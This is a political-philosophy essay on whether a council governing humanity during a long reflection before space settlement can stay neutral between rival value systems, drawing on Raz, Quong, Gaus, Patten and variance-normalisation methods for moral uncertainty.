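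Another possibility is to make every generation renew the rules. Thomas Jefferson proposed something like this in 1789, when he wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. This would prevent the first generation from binding the rest, but an interim of 10,000 years would need about 526 renewals in a row. Even if each renewal had a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of all of them succeeding would be about 0.5 per cent.

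## The perfectionist case against neutral stewards

Perfectionists reject the assumption behind the search for a fair stopping rule, that stewards ought to be neutral if they can. They hold that political institutions may, or should, promote what is truly good and discourage what is bad. The philosopher Franz Mang notes in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism* that perfectionists rarely ask anyone to become perfect, and that they defend familiar policies such as museum subsidies, nature reserves and lessons about the harm of drugs.

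Suppose that 500 years into the reflection most people have given up friendship, study and art for a device that keeps them mildly amused all day. Nobody forced them, and the device violates nobody's rights. A neutral council could discourage the device to keep the inquiry going, but not on the ground that its users are wasting their lives. A perfectionist thinks this is an excellent reason to discourage it, and that a council that ignored it for the next 9,500 years would be failing the people in its care.

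### Raz on options worth having

Joseph Raz gives the best-known liberal argument for perfectionism in *The Morality of Freedom*, the book in which he uses the Reds and Blues to test the idea of helping and hindering equally. He values autonomy, which a person has when she is partly the author of her own life. One of his examples is a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to live on and no way out. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear, but these choices are too trivial to make him autonomous.

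Raz thinks options must also be worth choosing. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that "protecting bad options does not enable one to enjoy valuable autonomy". Many good options exist only because other people sustain them. Nobody can be a judge without courts or play a symphony without an orchestra. He infers that a government that values autonomy must support worthwhile practices, and has no such reason to keep worthless ones available. But he would allow coercion only to prevent harm, including harm that people do to themselves, because a prisoner loses good options along with bad ones. A council that followed him would probably leave the amusement device legal, tax it, and spend the money on orchestras and clubs.

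Raz's view would also help with a problem the neutral council faced. That council could not say how much variety it was preserving without deciding which options mattered, and a council that accepted his view could make that decision. It would not count a world full of captives as an option, and it would not regret losing a thousand nearly identical amusements.

*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz goes too far in saying that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good and that bad options never matter. Wall also disagrees with Raz, arguing in *Autonomy and Options* that some people may not have an adequate range of options unless it includes some that are immoral in some respect. A recovering gambler who walks past a casino every day without going in has achieved something he could not have achieved in a town without one. Bad options are also useful during the reflection, because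 people may learn that a way of life is worthless by watching somebody try it. A council that closes such options early has to rely on its first impression of them.

### Quong on subsidies and equal status

Jonathan Quong replies to Raz in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). Suppose everyone already has a fair share of money, and the council taxes each person to make choir tickets cheaper. People who wanted to sing could have paid for it themselves, so Quong thinks the subsidy usually makes sense only if officials believe that citizens would otherwise choose badly. He argues that this negative judgement about their capacity to run their own lives is incompatible with their equal moral status, even if the singing does them good. He also thinks such policies are manipulative, because officials change an option's price to steer people's choices.

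George Sher answers the charge of manipulation by arguing that every government shapes its citizens' preferences and incentives, intentionally or not, so a government that does so deliberately need not leave them less autonomous. As for the charge of insult, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a state can enforce a disputed view of justice without implying that those who reject it lack a sense of justice. The state supposes only that they are mistaken, and it could suppose the same about their views of the good life. Richard Arneson holds in *Description of Research* that acting on a well-supported belief that someone is incompetent in some respect is never wrongfully disrespectful in itself.

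Some subsidies involve no such judgement. My neighbours and I may each want a choir and be willing to pay for it as long as the others pay too, so a tax can give us all what we want. Or the council may preserve a cathedral because it thinks beautiful things matter in themselves, not to improve anybody's life. Billingham, in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, argues that certain forms of perfectionism escape or answer all three of Quong's main charges, that perfectionism is manipulative, paternalistic and illegitimate.

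However, Quong's point about status has more force against stewards than against an ordinary arts ministry. The council asks people to help decide what should happen to the galaxy. If it also tells them that they cannot be trusted to decide how to spend their evenings, they may reasonably wonder how seriously it will take their answer.

### Arneson's autopsy and Gaus's demand for conclusive reasons

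In *Liberal neutrality on the good: An Autopsy* (2003), Arneson rejects the idea that liberals should extend religious toleration to every controversy about how to live. One argument he criticises is Ronald Dworkin's. Dworkin thought of a good life as a skilled response to a challenge, and doubted that anybody could improve the challenge by simplifying it beforehand. Dworkin's argument seems doubtful in ordinary cases. For example, a ranger who closes a rotten bridge does not spoil the walk for hikers who would have fallen through it.

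Arneson holds that the state does not necessarily disrespect people by promoting a sound doctrine. If there are good reasons to think that friendship is better than constant mild amusement, officials who offer those reasons are treating citizens as people who can follow an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two interpretations of respect, and Arneson's view is close to the first, on which respecting people means engaging their capacity to examine and revise their beliefs. On the second, it means respecting the beliefs themselves, if people have reached them reasonably and built their identity around them. Only the second supports neutrality, and it covers only beliefs central to someone's identity. Few people would feel, for example, that a tax on their favourite gadget attacked their identity.

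Gerald Gaus gives the strongest reply, which Mang (2013) sets out in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*. Gaus claims that nobody is naturally subject to another person's moral authority, so anyone who wants to coerce others needs a justification that is valid from their point of view as well as his own. Every rational and reflective citizen must have a conclusive reason to accept a law, even if its supporters are right. In his example, smokers and non-smokers may all value health and pleasure but rank them differently, so some smokers lack a conclusive reason to accept a law against smoking. Because people nearly always rank values differently, Gaus thinks almost no perfectionist policy is justified.

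But Gaus's requirement is very hard for any council to meet. An expansionist who is certain that settlement is right has no conclusive reason to accept the probe ban, and a preservationist has none to accept its end. Where no law is justified, Gaus's view leaves people free to act. That is tolerable for smoking, since each smoker mostly endangers himself, but it lets the first person to launch a self-replicating probe decide for everybody. Gaus's principle would protect citizens from their stewards but not from each other, unless it treats a launch as an imposition on others. Treating it that way again requires a view about who is entitled to the stars.

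A more practical argument for neutrality is that rulers are bad at recognising the good. Perfectionists answer that a government too foolish to promote the good would probably be too foolish to enforce justice as well. This is a fair reply for a state that can repeal its mistakes. Stewards have more reason to worry, since officially encouraging a mistaken idea of the good for 400 generations could leave nobody able to recognise the mistake.

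### Perfectionism without coercion

Moderate perfectionists try to meet these objections with a weaker position, which Joseph Chan introduced in 2000 and Mang has developed. They hold that the state may rely on piecemeal judgements about the good, such as that friendship and courage improve a person's life or that addiction to hard drugs ruins it. It does not have to derive these judgements from Aristotle, Confucius or any other complete philosophy. It can promote the good by, for example, paying for galleries or offering optional classes, without forcing anyone to live in a particular way.

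Mang qualifies the judgements so that they apply to "most, if not all, people", because some hermits do not need friends and a few musicians may have done their best work on drugs. He means that the evidence shows beyond reasonable doubt that the judgements are true of most people, not that most people believe them. He also concedes that the policy involves some indirect coercion, since taxpayers have no choice about paying for the galleries, but he thinks the benefit to citizens can justify it.

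Gaus could accept that friendship is good for nearly everyone and still object to the tax, because people can agree that something is good without agreeing that it is worth the money. Mang replies that a moderate state need not rank the goods, because it supports many of them at once. But the state must still divide its budget among them, and if it spends 60 of every 100 coins on art and 40 on sport, an athlete could dispute that choice. Every government makes such choices, including neutral ones that must divide money between courts and bridges, so this objection counts against Gaus's standard at least as much as against Mang's policy.

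Tahzib raises a different difficulty: moderate perfectionists have not shown that no reasonable person could reject their judgements. He would build a few of these judgements into the definition of an ideal citizen, much as Rawls builds in freedom and fairness. Mang prefers to rely on judgements that are both sound and widely shared. He says popularity alone is not enough, since racist beliefs have also been popular.

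The council could use Mang's approach to run the Earth during the interim. It could pay for clubs and parks, and warn people about the amusement device while leaving it on sale. But from the judgement that friendship is good for most people, we can't infer anything about whether to create another trillion people who would have friends. Moderate perfectionism has wide appeal because it leaves out the sort of question that the long reflection is meant to answer.

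### Wisdom and empathy

MacAskill wants the interim to promote intelligence and empathy. In an early book, Steven Wall distinguished policies that help people make their own decisions well from policies that encourage them to make particular decisions. Lessons in probability, or in noticing one's own excuses, seem to be the first kind. They can help an expansionist and a preservationist equally, as long as the teacher doesn't take all the examples of bad reasoning from one side.

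Empathy is harder to classify, because it can mean knowing what others feel or caring about it. The council could defend the knowledge as a kind of evidence, but knowledge alone is not safe, because understanding his victims makes a torturer better at torture. The stewards' real aim is for people to care, and caring is already a moral response. Using films to encourage it may also tilt the inquiry toward the suffering-focused view and away from the expansionist one. A film about burn victims can make almost anyone care about suffering, but nobody can film the people who will never exist if humanity stays on Earth.

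Even so, the case for teaching people to care about each other is strong. All six value systems allow concern about the pain of living people, although some settled doctrines would limit it. A society without that concern would also be a dangerous place to hold a debate. The council would just have to stop claiming that the policy assumes no view about value, and monitor which cases the teachers chose.

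Perfectionists also face the objection that living by values a person does not endorse does not improve that person's life. If the council made people attend classes in compassion and they resented them, their lives would be no better. But this objection applies only to policies meant to improve the lives of the people they target. The council may be teaching compassion mainly for the sake of the people its pupils will one day have power over.

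### Sadists and fanatics

David Althaus has written about people whom stewards might want to keep out of power. In "Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors" (2020), he and Tobias Baumann warned about leaders high in psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism, and suggested developing better ways to detect these traits. In 2024 Althaus considered fanaticism alongside malevolence. Unlike a sadist, who wants others to suffer, a fanatic may want a better world but is so sure of his doctrine that he will do terrible things to people who stand in its way.

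Neutralists and perfectionists both want to stop sadists from hurting people. Quong, a neutralist, can say that the victims have rights, and Raz, a perfectionist, can add that cruelty is worthless. They disagree about a sadist who hurts nobody, such as one who torments only game characters that feel nothing. Raz would allow the state to discourage him, for example by taxing the game, and Quong would not.

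A more serious disagreement concerns the future. Suppose that 2 per cent of people are sadists, and that the council's fallback divides the galaxies equally among everyone. On Ord's figure of about 20 billion reachable galaxies, the sadists would get 400 million, which they might use to create beings who exist only to suffer. A neutralist who wants to forbid this on the grounds of the victims' rights must hold that creating a being for a life of torment wrongs that being. Nearly everyone would agree, but this is a claim about what we owe to those who do not yet exist, and the reflection was supposed to leave such claims open. A council that refused to take sides in order to stay consistent would risk allowing this suffering.

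The council can limit the influence of sadists while still letting them speak and vote. It could ban cruelty, refuse to give sadists a share of the stars, and screen candidates for high office. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is malevolent, and that a test detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 candidates, it would flag 90 malevolent people and 495 others, so only about 15 per cent of those flagged would be malevolent. That is far too unreliable to justify taking away anybody's vote. The test works better as a filter for a hundred seats, because only ten of the 9,415 remaining candidates would be malevolent, and people wrongly flagged would lose only the chance of a powerful job.

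A test for fanaticism would make more harmful errors. If it measured certainty, it would flag believers with settled doctrines, most of whom may be peaceful, and anyone who is certain that torture is wrong. It would be fairer to test whether a candidate would impose a view by force or refuse to leave office after losing a vote. An expansionist who planned a secret launch should fail that test, and an Amish farmer should pass. But malevolent examiners could use the results to remove rivals, so a council that adopts screening must worry about them too.

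### Rawls's limit to reasonable views

Rawls keeps out sadists and fanatics differently. His state owes neutrality only to reasonable people, who are willing to offer others fair terms and to accept that honest people can disagree. He attributes such disagreement to what he calls the burdens of judgement: evidence is complicated, people weigh it differently, concepts are vague, experiences vary, different kinds of considerations support each side, and nobody can realise every value at once.

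Whether this limit is partial depends on how demanding it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three possible standards for a reasonable view of the good. The strictest requires that people who hold the view would continue to accept it as they learned more and reflected critically, which could exclude many religions and perhaps most popular philosophies. A more lenient standard requires them to be consistent and to respond to new evidence that they become aware of. The most lenient requires only that the view result from an effort to find meaning in life, so it admits astrology and the view of a fanatic who found meaning in a holy war.

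Arneson presses this point in a talk that Mandle (2008) summarises in *Liberal Neutrality Conference*. He argues that if "reasonable" is a broad category, reasonable people agree on too little to settle any policy. If it is narrow, their doctrines no longer differ much, so there is little to be neutral between. Arneson also finds it incoherent to affirm a doctrine while calling its opponents fully rational, at least once both sides have shared their reasons, because anyone who thinks the evidence is inconclusive should be unsure.

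This last claim may be too strong, since two doctors can disagree about an X-ray without either being irrational. But supporters of the long reflection should welcome it. They want people to be unsure, and a council that is unsure whether to settle the galaxy has a good reason not to teach that settlement is wrong. On Arneson's argument, then, stewards may act on what they have strong evidence for, such as the badness of cruelty, but should otherwise hold back.

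Neutralists may reply that critics focus too much on extreme cases. *Defending Neutrality*, in Liberal Currents, argues that critics start from absurd cases, such as tolerating Nazis, and infer that neutrality is impossible everywhere. It recommends starting with an easy case and working outwards. The council can exclude the builders of prison worlds and still be fair between painters and footballers, but in excluding them it relies on a moral view about how people should treat each other. Most believers can meet Rawls's condition without changing their religion, but the Calvinist who wants everyone to obey God cannot, and from his point of view the limit is biased.

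### Respect, uncertainty and peace

If neutral stewards must rely on some moral view, they need to say which one. An essay in The New York Review of Books contrasts a liberalism that starts from neutrality with one that starts from equality. Liberals who treat neutrality as basic can be accused of believing in nothing, while those who start from equality can say that enforcing even the best theory of how to live fails to treat people with equal respect. Others defend neutrality by appealing to uncertainty about what is valuable, or to the danger of war between people who disagree.

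These foundations would produce different interim regimes. Suppose the council has to give weight to three groups, with the invented shares in this table.

| Value system | Share of people | Chance of being right, according to careful judges | Share of military power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionist | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Suffering-focused | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Present-people | 60% | 20% | 20% |

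A council that bases its neutrality on respect looks mainly at the first column, since each person counts equally and the present-people group is the largest. It must also protect each individual from certain kinds of treatment, regardless of how people vote. Withholding a cure for ageing so that later generations can think in peace would be hard to justify to a woman who will die without it. At the conference Mandle attended, the philosopher Anthony Appiah gave the example of a government that bans Sikhs from wearing turbans because bigots attack those who do. Safety is a neutral reason, but Appiah thinks the ban would be wrong because equal respect requires the state to tolerate the turban. A council that cared only about peace might well adopt the ban.

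A council that bases its neutrality on uncertainty looks at the second column. Strictly speaking, it owes the groups nothing and considers their views only because they might be right. It should therefore give some weight to a credible view that nobody holds, and almost none to a popular one that makes no sense. Its reason for neutrality also weakens as people learn more. If the suffering-focused view came to look 99 per cent likely, the council would have little reason to keep treating the three views alike. Scepticism would not be a better basis for neutrality, because if no view about value were more justified than any other, the view that stewards should be neutral would be no more justified than the rest.

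For a council that wants peace, the third column matters most, because the group with the most weapons can do the most damage if it is unhappy. The expansionists get the largest concessions, and armed sadists get some too. If the suffering-focused group disarmed, a council that cared only about peace could ignore it. Where nobody is ready to fight, the need for peace gives the council no reason to be neutral.

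The council could combine the three, for instance by protecting everyone's basic rights, weighting arguments by their credibility, and making a few concessions to prevent war. It would still have to decide what to do when they conflicted, and people with different values would decide differently. Each of the three also depends on a value judgment. Respect presupposes that persons have a special standing, which a preservationist may deny. Uncertainty presupposes that the truth about value matters more than loyalty to one's tradition. And a fanatic may think peace is worth less than victory.

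### Whether a non-neutral foundation is a contradiction

Resting on a disputed foundation would make neutrality self-refuting only if the ideal required neutrality about everything, which hardly any philosopher defends. Peter de Marneffe draws a distinction like Larmore's between neutral principles and neutral justifications for them. He defends legislative neutrality, which forbids a government to restrict liberty for non-neutral reasons. He points out that this does not depend on foundational neutrality, which requires a theory of justice to assume nothing about what kinds of life are best.

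A referee may be fair because she loves football. Someone who thinks football is a waste of time can reject that reason, but he cannot infer that she favours the home side. Similarly, a council that protects every value system out of respect for persons may be neutral between expansionists and preservationists, but it is not neutral about whether every value system should be protected. *The Fluidity of Neutrality* (2009) similarly concludes that government neutrality is unsustainable as a highly abstract ideal but remains valuable where officials would do better not to take a position, as with religion.

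De Marneffe's account has a weakness, however. He lists twelve kinds of non-neutral reason, such as that an activity displeases God or that a person's idea of the good is false, but admits that he cannot find a feature they all share. If he is right, "neutral" is a convenient label for a list of banned arguments. A council that used his list for new questions about galaxies and artificial minds would have to extend it case by case, without a general principle to guide it.

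MacAskill's test for interim commitments allows each side to support neutrality for its own reasons, without a common foundation. The weak could support it because they want peace, and the doubtful because they want to learn. This works as long as everyone has the same rules in mind, but the table gives each side a reason to support a different version. Expansionists would agree to a neutrality that weighted each side by its weapons, and present-people to one that weighted each side by its number of people. The disagreement would become clear when the council made its first decision.

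### When justice is open too

*Politics, Neutrality, and the Good* (2009) explains that the liberal state upholds rights and principles of justice without making assumptions about what a flourishing life contains. The state can stay neutral about the good because it is committed to a view of the right. The council has no such commitment to rely on, since the long reflection leaves the right open too.

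The split causes problems even within a state. Michael Sandel, reviewing Rawls's book in an essay also called *Political Liberalism* (1994), doubts that anyone can always identify rights without relying on some view of the good. He cites the 1858 debates, in which Stephen Douglas wanted the national government to take no position on whether slavery was wrong and to let each territory choose. Abraham Lincoln answered that this policy made sense only for someone who did not think slavery a grave wrong. Sandel argues similarly that a state that leaves abortion to individual women still takes a position on what a fetus is, because it would hardly allow that choice if it held that a fetus had the same rights as a child. A council takes a comparable position about the worlds at stake whether it leaves settlement to individual choice or forbids it.

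The asymmetry objection generalises the complaint. Reasonable people disagree about the good life, but they also disagree about justice, for example over taxes and punishment. If disagreement is a reason for the state not to act on a view of the good, it should equally be a reason not to act on a view of justice. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* presents this as a dilemma in which a liberalism of this kind is either incoherent or sets an implausibly high bar for legitimate state action.

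Quong replies by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. Suppose two citizens argue about inheritance tax. Both think that children should have a fair start and that people may give away what they own, but they weigh these considerations differently. Quong calls this disagreement justificatory, because they share premises that could justify a decision to either of them. If they instead argue about whether gambling is sinful, and one relies on scripture that the other rejects, their disagreement is foundational, because they share no standard for judging the question. Someone who loses the first dispute can see the law as a mistaken application of his own values, while someone who loses the second has to obey a law based on somebody else's values.

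In the 3:16 AM interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong explains that reasonable disagreements about justice are justificatory by definition. He defines reasonable people as those who share an ideal of society as a fair system of cooperation, so any dispute between them about justice takes place within that ideal. This answers the objection for people who share the ideal, but critics reply that some disagreements about the good also look justificatory. For example, two members of an arts committee may value both beauty and skill but differ about opera. *A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* argues that people can also reasonably dispute reciprocity, the commitment on which the shared ideal depends. Billingham adds that if Quong may address only people who accept fair cooperation, perfectionists may address only those who also accept that some ways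 of life are better than others.

Part of Quong's reply carries over to the long reflection. Expansionists and people with the present-people view can both accept that everyone now alive should live together on fair terms. If they disagree about how to divide seats on the council or how much tax to pay for the inquiry, they can argue from shared premises. Those premises may even support a ban on private launches, on the ground that one person should not decide for everyone else.

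But fair cooperation among the living does not settle what they owe to people who will exist only if somebody launches a probe. Those people cannot contribute to our society or object to its terms. Expansionists think that never creating them would be an enormous loss, while their opponents think there would be nobody to suffer it. This disagreement is about what morality requires, and possibly about justice, yet it looks as foundational as a religious dispute. So does the dispute over whether wild planets have claims of their own. On Quong's account, the council could not legitimately coerce anyone on the basis of either side's answer. It could hold the probes back while people decide together, but it would have no basis for a final decision that the losers could recognise as legitimate. Quong could avoid this by defining reasonable people as those who share a particular population ethics,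 but that would settle the question before the reflection began.

### Wall's "Neutralism for Perfectionists"

Perfectionists can accept some neutrality. In "Neutralism for Perfectionists" (2010), Wall starts from the idea that there are many good ways to live and that reason cannot always rank them. He proposes that, to the extent that the state promotes the good at all, it should be neutral between ideals of the good when they are real possibilities for people in that society, they have followers there, and reason cannot rank one above another. Favouring one of these ideals over another would be arbitrary. But the state may favour all of them over a worthless ideal, even if that one has followers too. The council could treat scholars, athletes and devoted parents alike, and still discourage the amusement device.

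In *Limited Neutrality*, Nielsen (2005) asks whether a neutrality with so many limits is coherent and still differs from liberal perfectionism. Wall's version is coherent because it follows from a single idea about when a government has a reason to prefer one life to another. It is also openly perfectionist, since somebody has to judge which ideals are worthless and which are tied.

It does not fit the long reflection very well as it stands. Wall has in mind good ideals that no further inquiry could rank, such as a life of scholarship and a life of sport. Expansion and preservation are probably not like this. Nobody yet knows whether galaxies full of happy people are enormously valuable, but if they are, preservationists are badly wrong. The condition that an ideal must have followers is also awkward, because the best view may be one that nobody has thought of.

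A perfectionist could extend the principle from views that reason cannot rank to views that people cannot yet rank. A council that favoured expansion today would be acting without adequate evidence, which seems arbitrary in much the way Wall objects to. This would give perfectionist stewards a reason to treat the main contenders evenly, but not to count sadists among them. At first, they might adopt the same rules as a council that followed Quong, but the two councils would later diverge. Suppose that after 3,000 years nearly all careful people have concluded that preservationism is a mistake, while a reasonable minority still believes in it. The perfectionist council could begin to teach against it in schools. Quong's council would have to keep treating the view as it had before, for as long as reasonable people held it.

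## Weaker forms of neutrality that might be workable

Neither of these councils would affect every value system equally, and no council could claim to do so without first defending a baseline. But a council could promise only to treat the value systems alike and accept unequal results, to compensate those that lose by waiting, or to give each the same influence over its decisions. It could also stop claiming to be neutral, and either hand out the resources at once or admit which side it takes.

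### Patten's neutrality of treatment

In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes between a state's intention, the policy it adopts, and the policy's effects. Neutrality of aim concerns the intention, and neutrality of effect concerns the effects. Patten thinks philosophers have neglected the policy itself. On his standard, neutrality of treatment, a state is neutral when its policies are equally accommodating to rival conceptions of the good, even if some conceptions then do better than others.

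He thinks neutrality of aim is too easy to satisfy, since a state could establish an official church and still be neutral if it only aimed to look more legitimate. He thinks neutrality of effect is too hard to satisfy, since even protecting basic liberties violates it.

Patten therefore needs a way to measure what the state gives people that does not depend on how well they do with it. He compares the state to a philanthropist supporting two projects. She can give them equal sums or the sums that would make them equally successful, and these are usually different divisions. In another of his examples, a town opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, so the softball players get their games and the cricketers never find enough players. The effects are very unequal, but the town has treated both groups alike because it gave them the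 same right to use the field.

Suppose the council controls the energy and raw materials of the solar system during the interim. Patten describes three ways for a state to treat people neutrally, and each suggests a rule for holding these resources:

- Under privatization, the state sets general rules and otherwise neither helps nor hinders anyone, as when it protects religious freedom or leaves people to buy what they like. The council would give everybody the same tradable allowance and let them spend it.
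- Under generic entanglement, the state provides things that nearly everyone uses, such as a fire brigade that protects synagogues and cinemas alike. The council would pay for hospitals and for defence against asteroids.
- Under evenhandedness, the state provides different things of roughly equal value to different groups. A town with a skateboard park would also build a swimming pool and squash courts. The council would fund propulsion research for expansionists, research on consciousness for suffering-focused people, and wild reserves for preservationists.

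An allowance could be very generous. *Splitting the Sun Equally*, a 2026 blog post, considers giving each person one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy output. Each person would then have about 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. The post also warns that legal limits would do more harm than good while hardly anyone collects sunlight in space, and would become useful only once spacecraft surround the Sun.

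Patten's field shows a difficulty with the approach. Softball players and cricketers can both use an open field, but suppose some residents want it left as a meadow. If the town lets everyone play, these residents get nothing, and if it lets nobody play, the players get nothing. Preservationists are in the same position as these residents, because they can leave their own allowances unspent but their neighbours will still spend theirs. Under evenhandedness they would at least get a reserve, but the council would have to decide how large a reserve is equivalent to a propulsion laboratory. It could value the reserve at the price others would have paid to use it. That would suit people who see wilderness as one possible use of land, but not those who think nobody has the right to sell it.

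### What fair treatment permits

Patten defends neutral treatment on grounds of fairness. Suppose a town uses general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse stadium and builds nothing for anyone else. Everybody may use the stadium, but people who dislike lacrosse have paid for other people's hobby. Patten says the town has denied them a fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning the chance to live by their own values. A special tax on lacrosse tickets would wrong the players in the same way, even if the town spent the money on schools.

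Patten makes a similar objection to perfectionist policies. A tax on the amusement device might persuade most of its users to take up friendship and art. The remaining users would be worse off, because they would pay the tax and have fewer companions who shared their interest. He thinks this is always a reason against such a policy, though not always a sufficient one.

He allows a state to depart from neutral treatment, depending on how badly the departure damages people's opportunity to live by their values, how important its purpose is, and whether a milder measure would achieve that purpose. The state needs an especially strong reason where religion, family or sexuality is at stake.

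Patten's standard gives sensible results for interim rules. The probe ban treats expansionists worse than preservationists, since it forbids what expansionists most want to do. But the ban sets them back very little if it ends on time, it prevents a mistake that nobody could correct, and no milder rule would clearly be enough. If a rule withheld treatments for ageing, people who hold the present-people view would lose their lives. The council could also avoid most of the danger without such a rule, for example by allowing the treatments and studying their effects on society. The standard therefore permits the ban and probably forbids withholding the treatments, whereas neutrality of aim could permit both.

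Suffering-focused people may still object that careless neighbours receive the same allowance as careful ones. People with a settled doctrine who want to rule over unbelievers could also complain, because Patten leaves such views off the list and they would get no protection.

Patten also considers the objection that equal treatment confirms the advantages of whoever is already popular or strong. He replies that few people would accuse the town of favouring softball just because the cricketers were short of players. But he admits that the dispute depends on a larger question, whether fairness concerns the resources people receive or how well their lives go. His standard relies on the view that fairness concerns resources, so a council that adopted it would be taking a position on justice, which the reflection was supposed to leave open.

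### Larger shares for those who wait

The council could instead promise a larger share of the future to value systems that lose by waiting. If a group is entitled to a share s and the delay destroys a fraction L of the total, the group needs a new share of

s / (1 − L)

to end up with as much as before. This is a small adjustment for expansionists. If they are entitled to a tenth of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies, a wait of 10,000 years takes about 4,000 of their two billion. People with the easily satisfied view could give up 4,000 galaxies without noticing. The council could not compensate everyone in this way, because the shares cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so somebody must be willing to take less.

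The risk of a broken promise matters far more than the lost galaxies. Suppose the council's successors have a 1 per cent chance of cancelling the arrangement in each century. The chance that it survives for 10,000 years is then about 37 per cent, so expansionists would need a share about 2.7 times as large to keep the same expected share. A group entitled to 10 per cent would need 27 per cent, and a group entitled to 40 per cent would need more than 100 per cent. A council that wanted to compensate people for waiting would have to make the promise very hard to break, and that is a kind of lock-in.

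A larger share in 10,000 years is useless to people who will be dead by then, but they might be able to sell it. Expansionists would gladly pay for hospitals and research on ageing this century in return for two billion galaxies later. Both sides would gain, and people who hold the present-people view would receive their compensation while alive. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* develops a related idea for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory receives a share of her resources, as if it owned property, and the theories can trade and make contracts about the future. Selling future shares would not help, however, if the council had banned the treatments, because no amount of money could then buy them.

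A larger share is still worth nothing to strict preservationists, who think a single probe would spoil the cosmos. A lottery might serve them better. Compare a permanent reserve covering a tenth of the galaxies with a 10 per cent chance that people leave all of them alone forever:

| Policy | Expansionists' expected result | Strict preservationists' expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Settle nine-tenths, reserve one-tenth | 90 | 0 |
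| Lottery with a 10 per cent chance of no settlement | 90 | 10 |

The lottery gives strict preservationists a real chance and leaves expansionists no worse off on average. But milder preservationists would probably prefer the certain reserve, and expansionists might not want to risk everything on one draw. The result would also not depend on anything people had learned during the reflection.

DeVries (2020) rejects "hands-on neutrality", in which a state evens out the advantages it has given to different conceptions of the good, because every version fails to respect citizens as moral equals. But DeVries defends lottery-based neutrality for a narrower set of cases. An all-or-nothing choice about the stars is plausibly one of them, although the loser could never enter another draw.

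### Equal say through equal variance

The council could divide influence over its decisions instead of dividing resources. Supporters of each value system would score every option, and the council would choose the one with the highest total. But if expansionists count lives and preservationists use a scale from 0 to 10, the expansionists will always win.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose to rescale the scores so that they all have the same variance. They mainly discuss a single person who is unsure between moral theories and weights each theory's scores by how likely she thinks it is to be true. The same method works for groups. The variance of a list of scores u₁ to uₙ with mean m is

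σ² = [(u₁ − m)² + … + (uₙ − m)²] / n

It measures how spread out the scores are. If we divide every score by σ, the standard deviation, the new scores have a variance of 1.

A simpler method stretches each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1, but Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that this gives some theories far too much influence. They imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. The absolutist theory sorts almost all actions into permissible and forbidden, so the simpler method treats one lie as being as bad on that theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie would have to tell the truth even though she is 99 per cent confident that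 she should lie. Equal variance reduces the absolutist theory's influence, because its scores cluster at the two ends of the scale and so have a large spread.

They also offer two mathematical arguments. The first measures a theory's influence by its distance from a theory that is indifferent between all options. Under the usual measure of distance, this equals the standard deviation. The second measures a theory's voting power by how much a little extra confidence in it improves decisions by its own standards. Their preferred version of each argument supports variance, but other measures of distance or voting power support different methods, and they call their conclusion tentative.

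Suppose the council gives expansionists and preservationists equal weight and considers three options: wait, act by launching now, or compromise by opening a few hundred stars. The raw scores below are invented and have standard deviations of 41.1 and 4.11.

| Option | Expansionist score | Preservationist score | Expansionist, rescaled | Preservationist, rescaled | Rescaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
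| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| Compromise | 60 | 6 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2.92 |
| Act | 100 | 0 | 2.43 | 0 | 2.43 |

If the council simply added up the raw scores, acting would win with 100. With equal variance, the compromise wins.

Now someone proposes a fourth option, a careless launch of badly designed probes that destroy wild places on Earth and many other worlds but make few worlds habitable. Both groups think this is worse than the compromise. Adding it changes the standard deviations to 35.6 and 11.5.

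| Option | Expansionist score | Preservationist score | Expansionist, rescaled | Preservationist, rescaled | Rescaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Compromise | 60 | 6 | 1.68 | 0.52 | 2.20 |
| Act | 100 | 0 | 2.81 | 0 | 2.81 |
| Careless launch | 50 | −20 | 1.40 | −1.73 | −0.33 |

Acting now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the original three options. Preservationists score the careless launch so low that the differences between their other scores look small by comparison. Expansionists could therefore get their way by adding a terrible option that nobody would choose.

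Preservationists could respond by lying. If they scored the careless launch 0 instead of −20, the compromise would win again, by 3.10 to 2.81. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on earlier work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, reports that these weaknesses are general. If a rescaling method never picks an option when every theory prefers another, then irrelevant options can change its choice and people can gain by lying, unless the method lets one theory dictate the result.

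Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recognise the problem with menus. They show that any statistical method that rescales scores separately for each decision can go round in a circle, choosing B over A, C over B, and A over C. They prefer to rescale once, across all the decisions that might ever arise, weighted by how likely each one seemed at the start. The careless launch would then already be in the calculation, so proposing it would change nothing. But the council would need to assign a probability to every choice it might face in 10,000 years, and people would argue about those probabilities instead of the menu. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that this version is much harder to use, but say they are describing what makes a decision correct, which may differ from the procedure people should follow.

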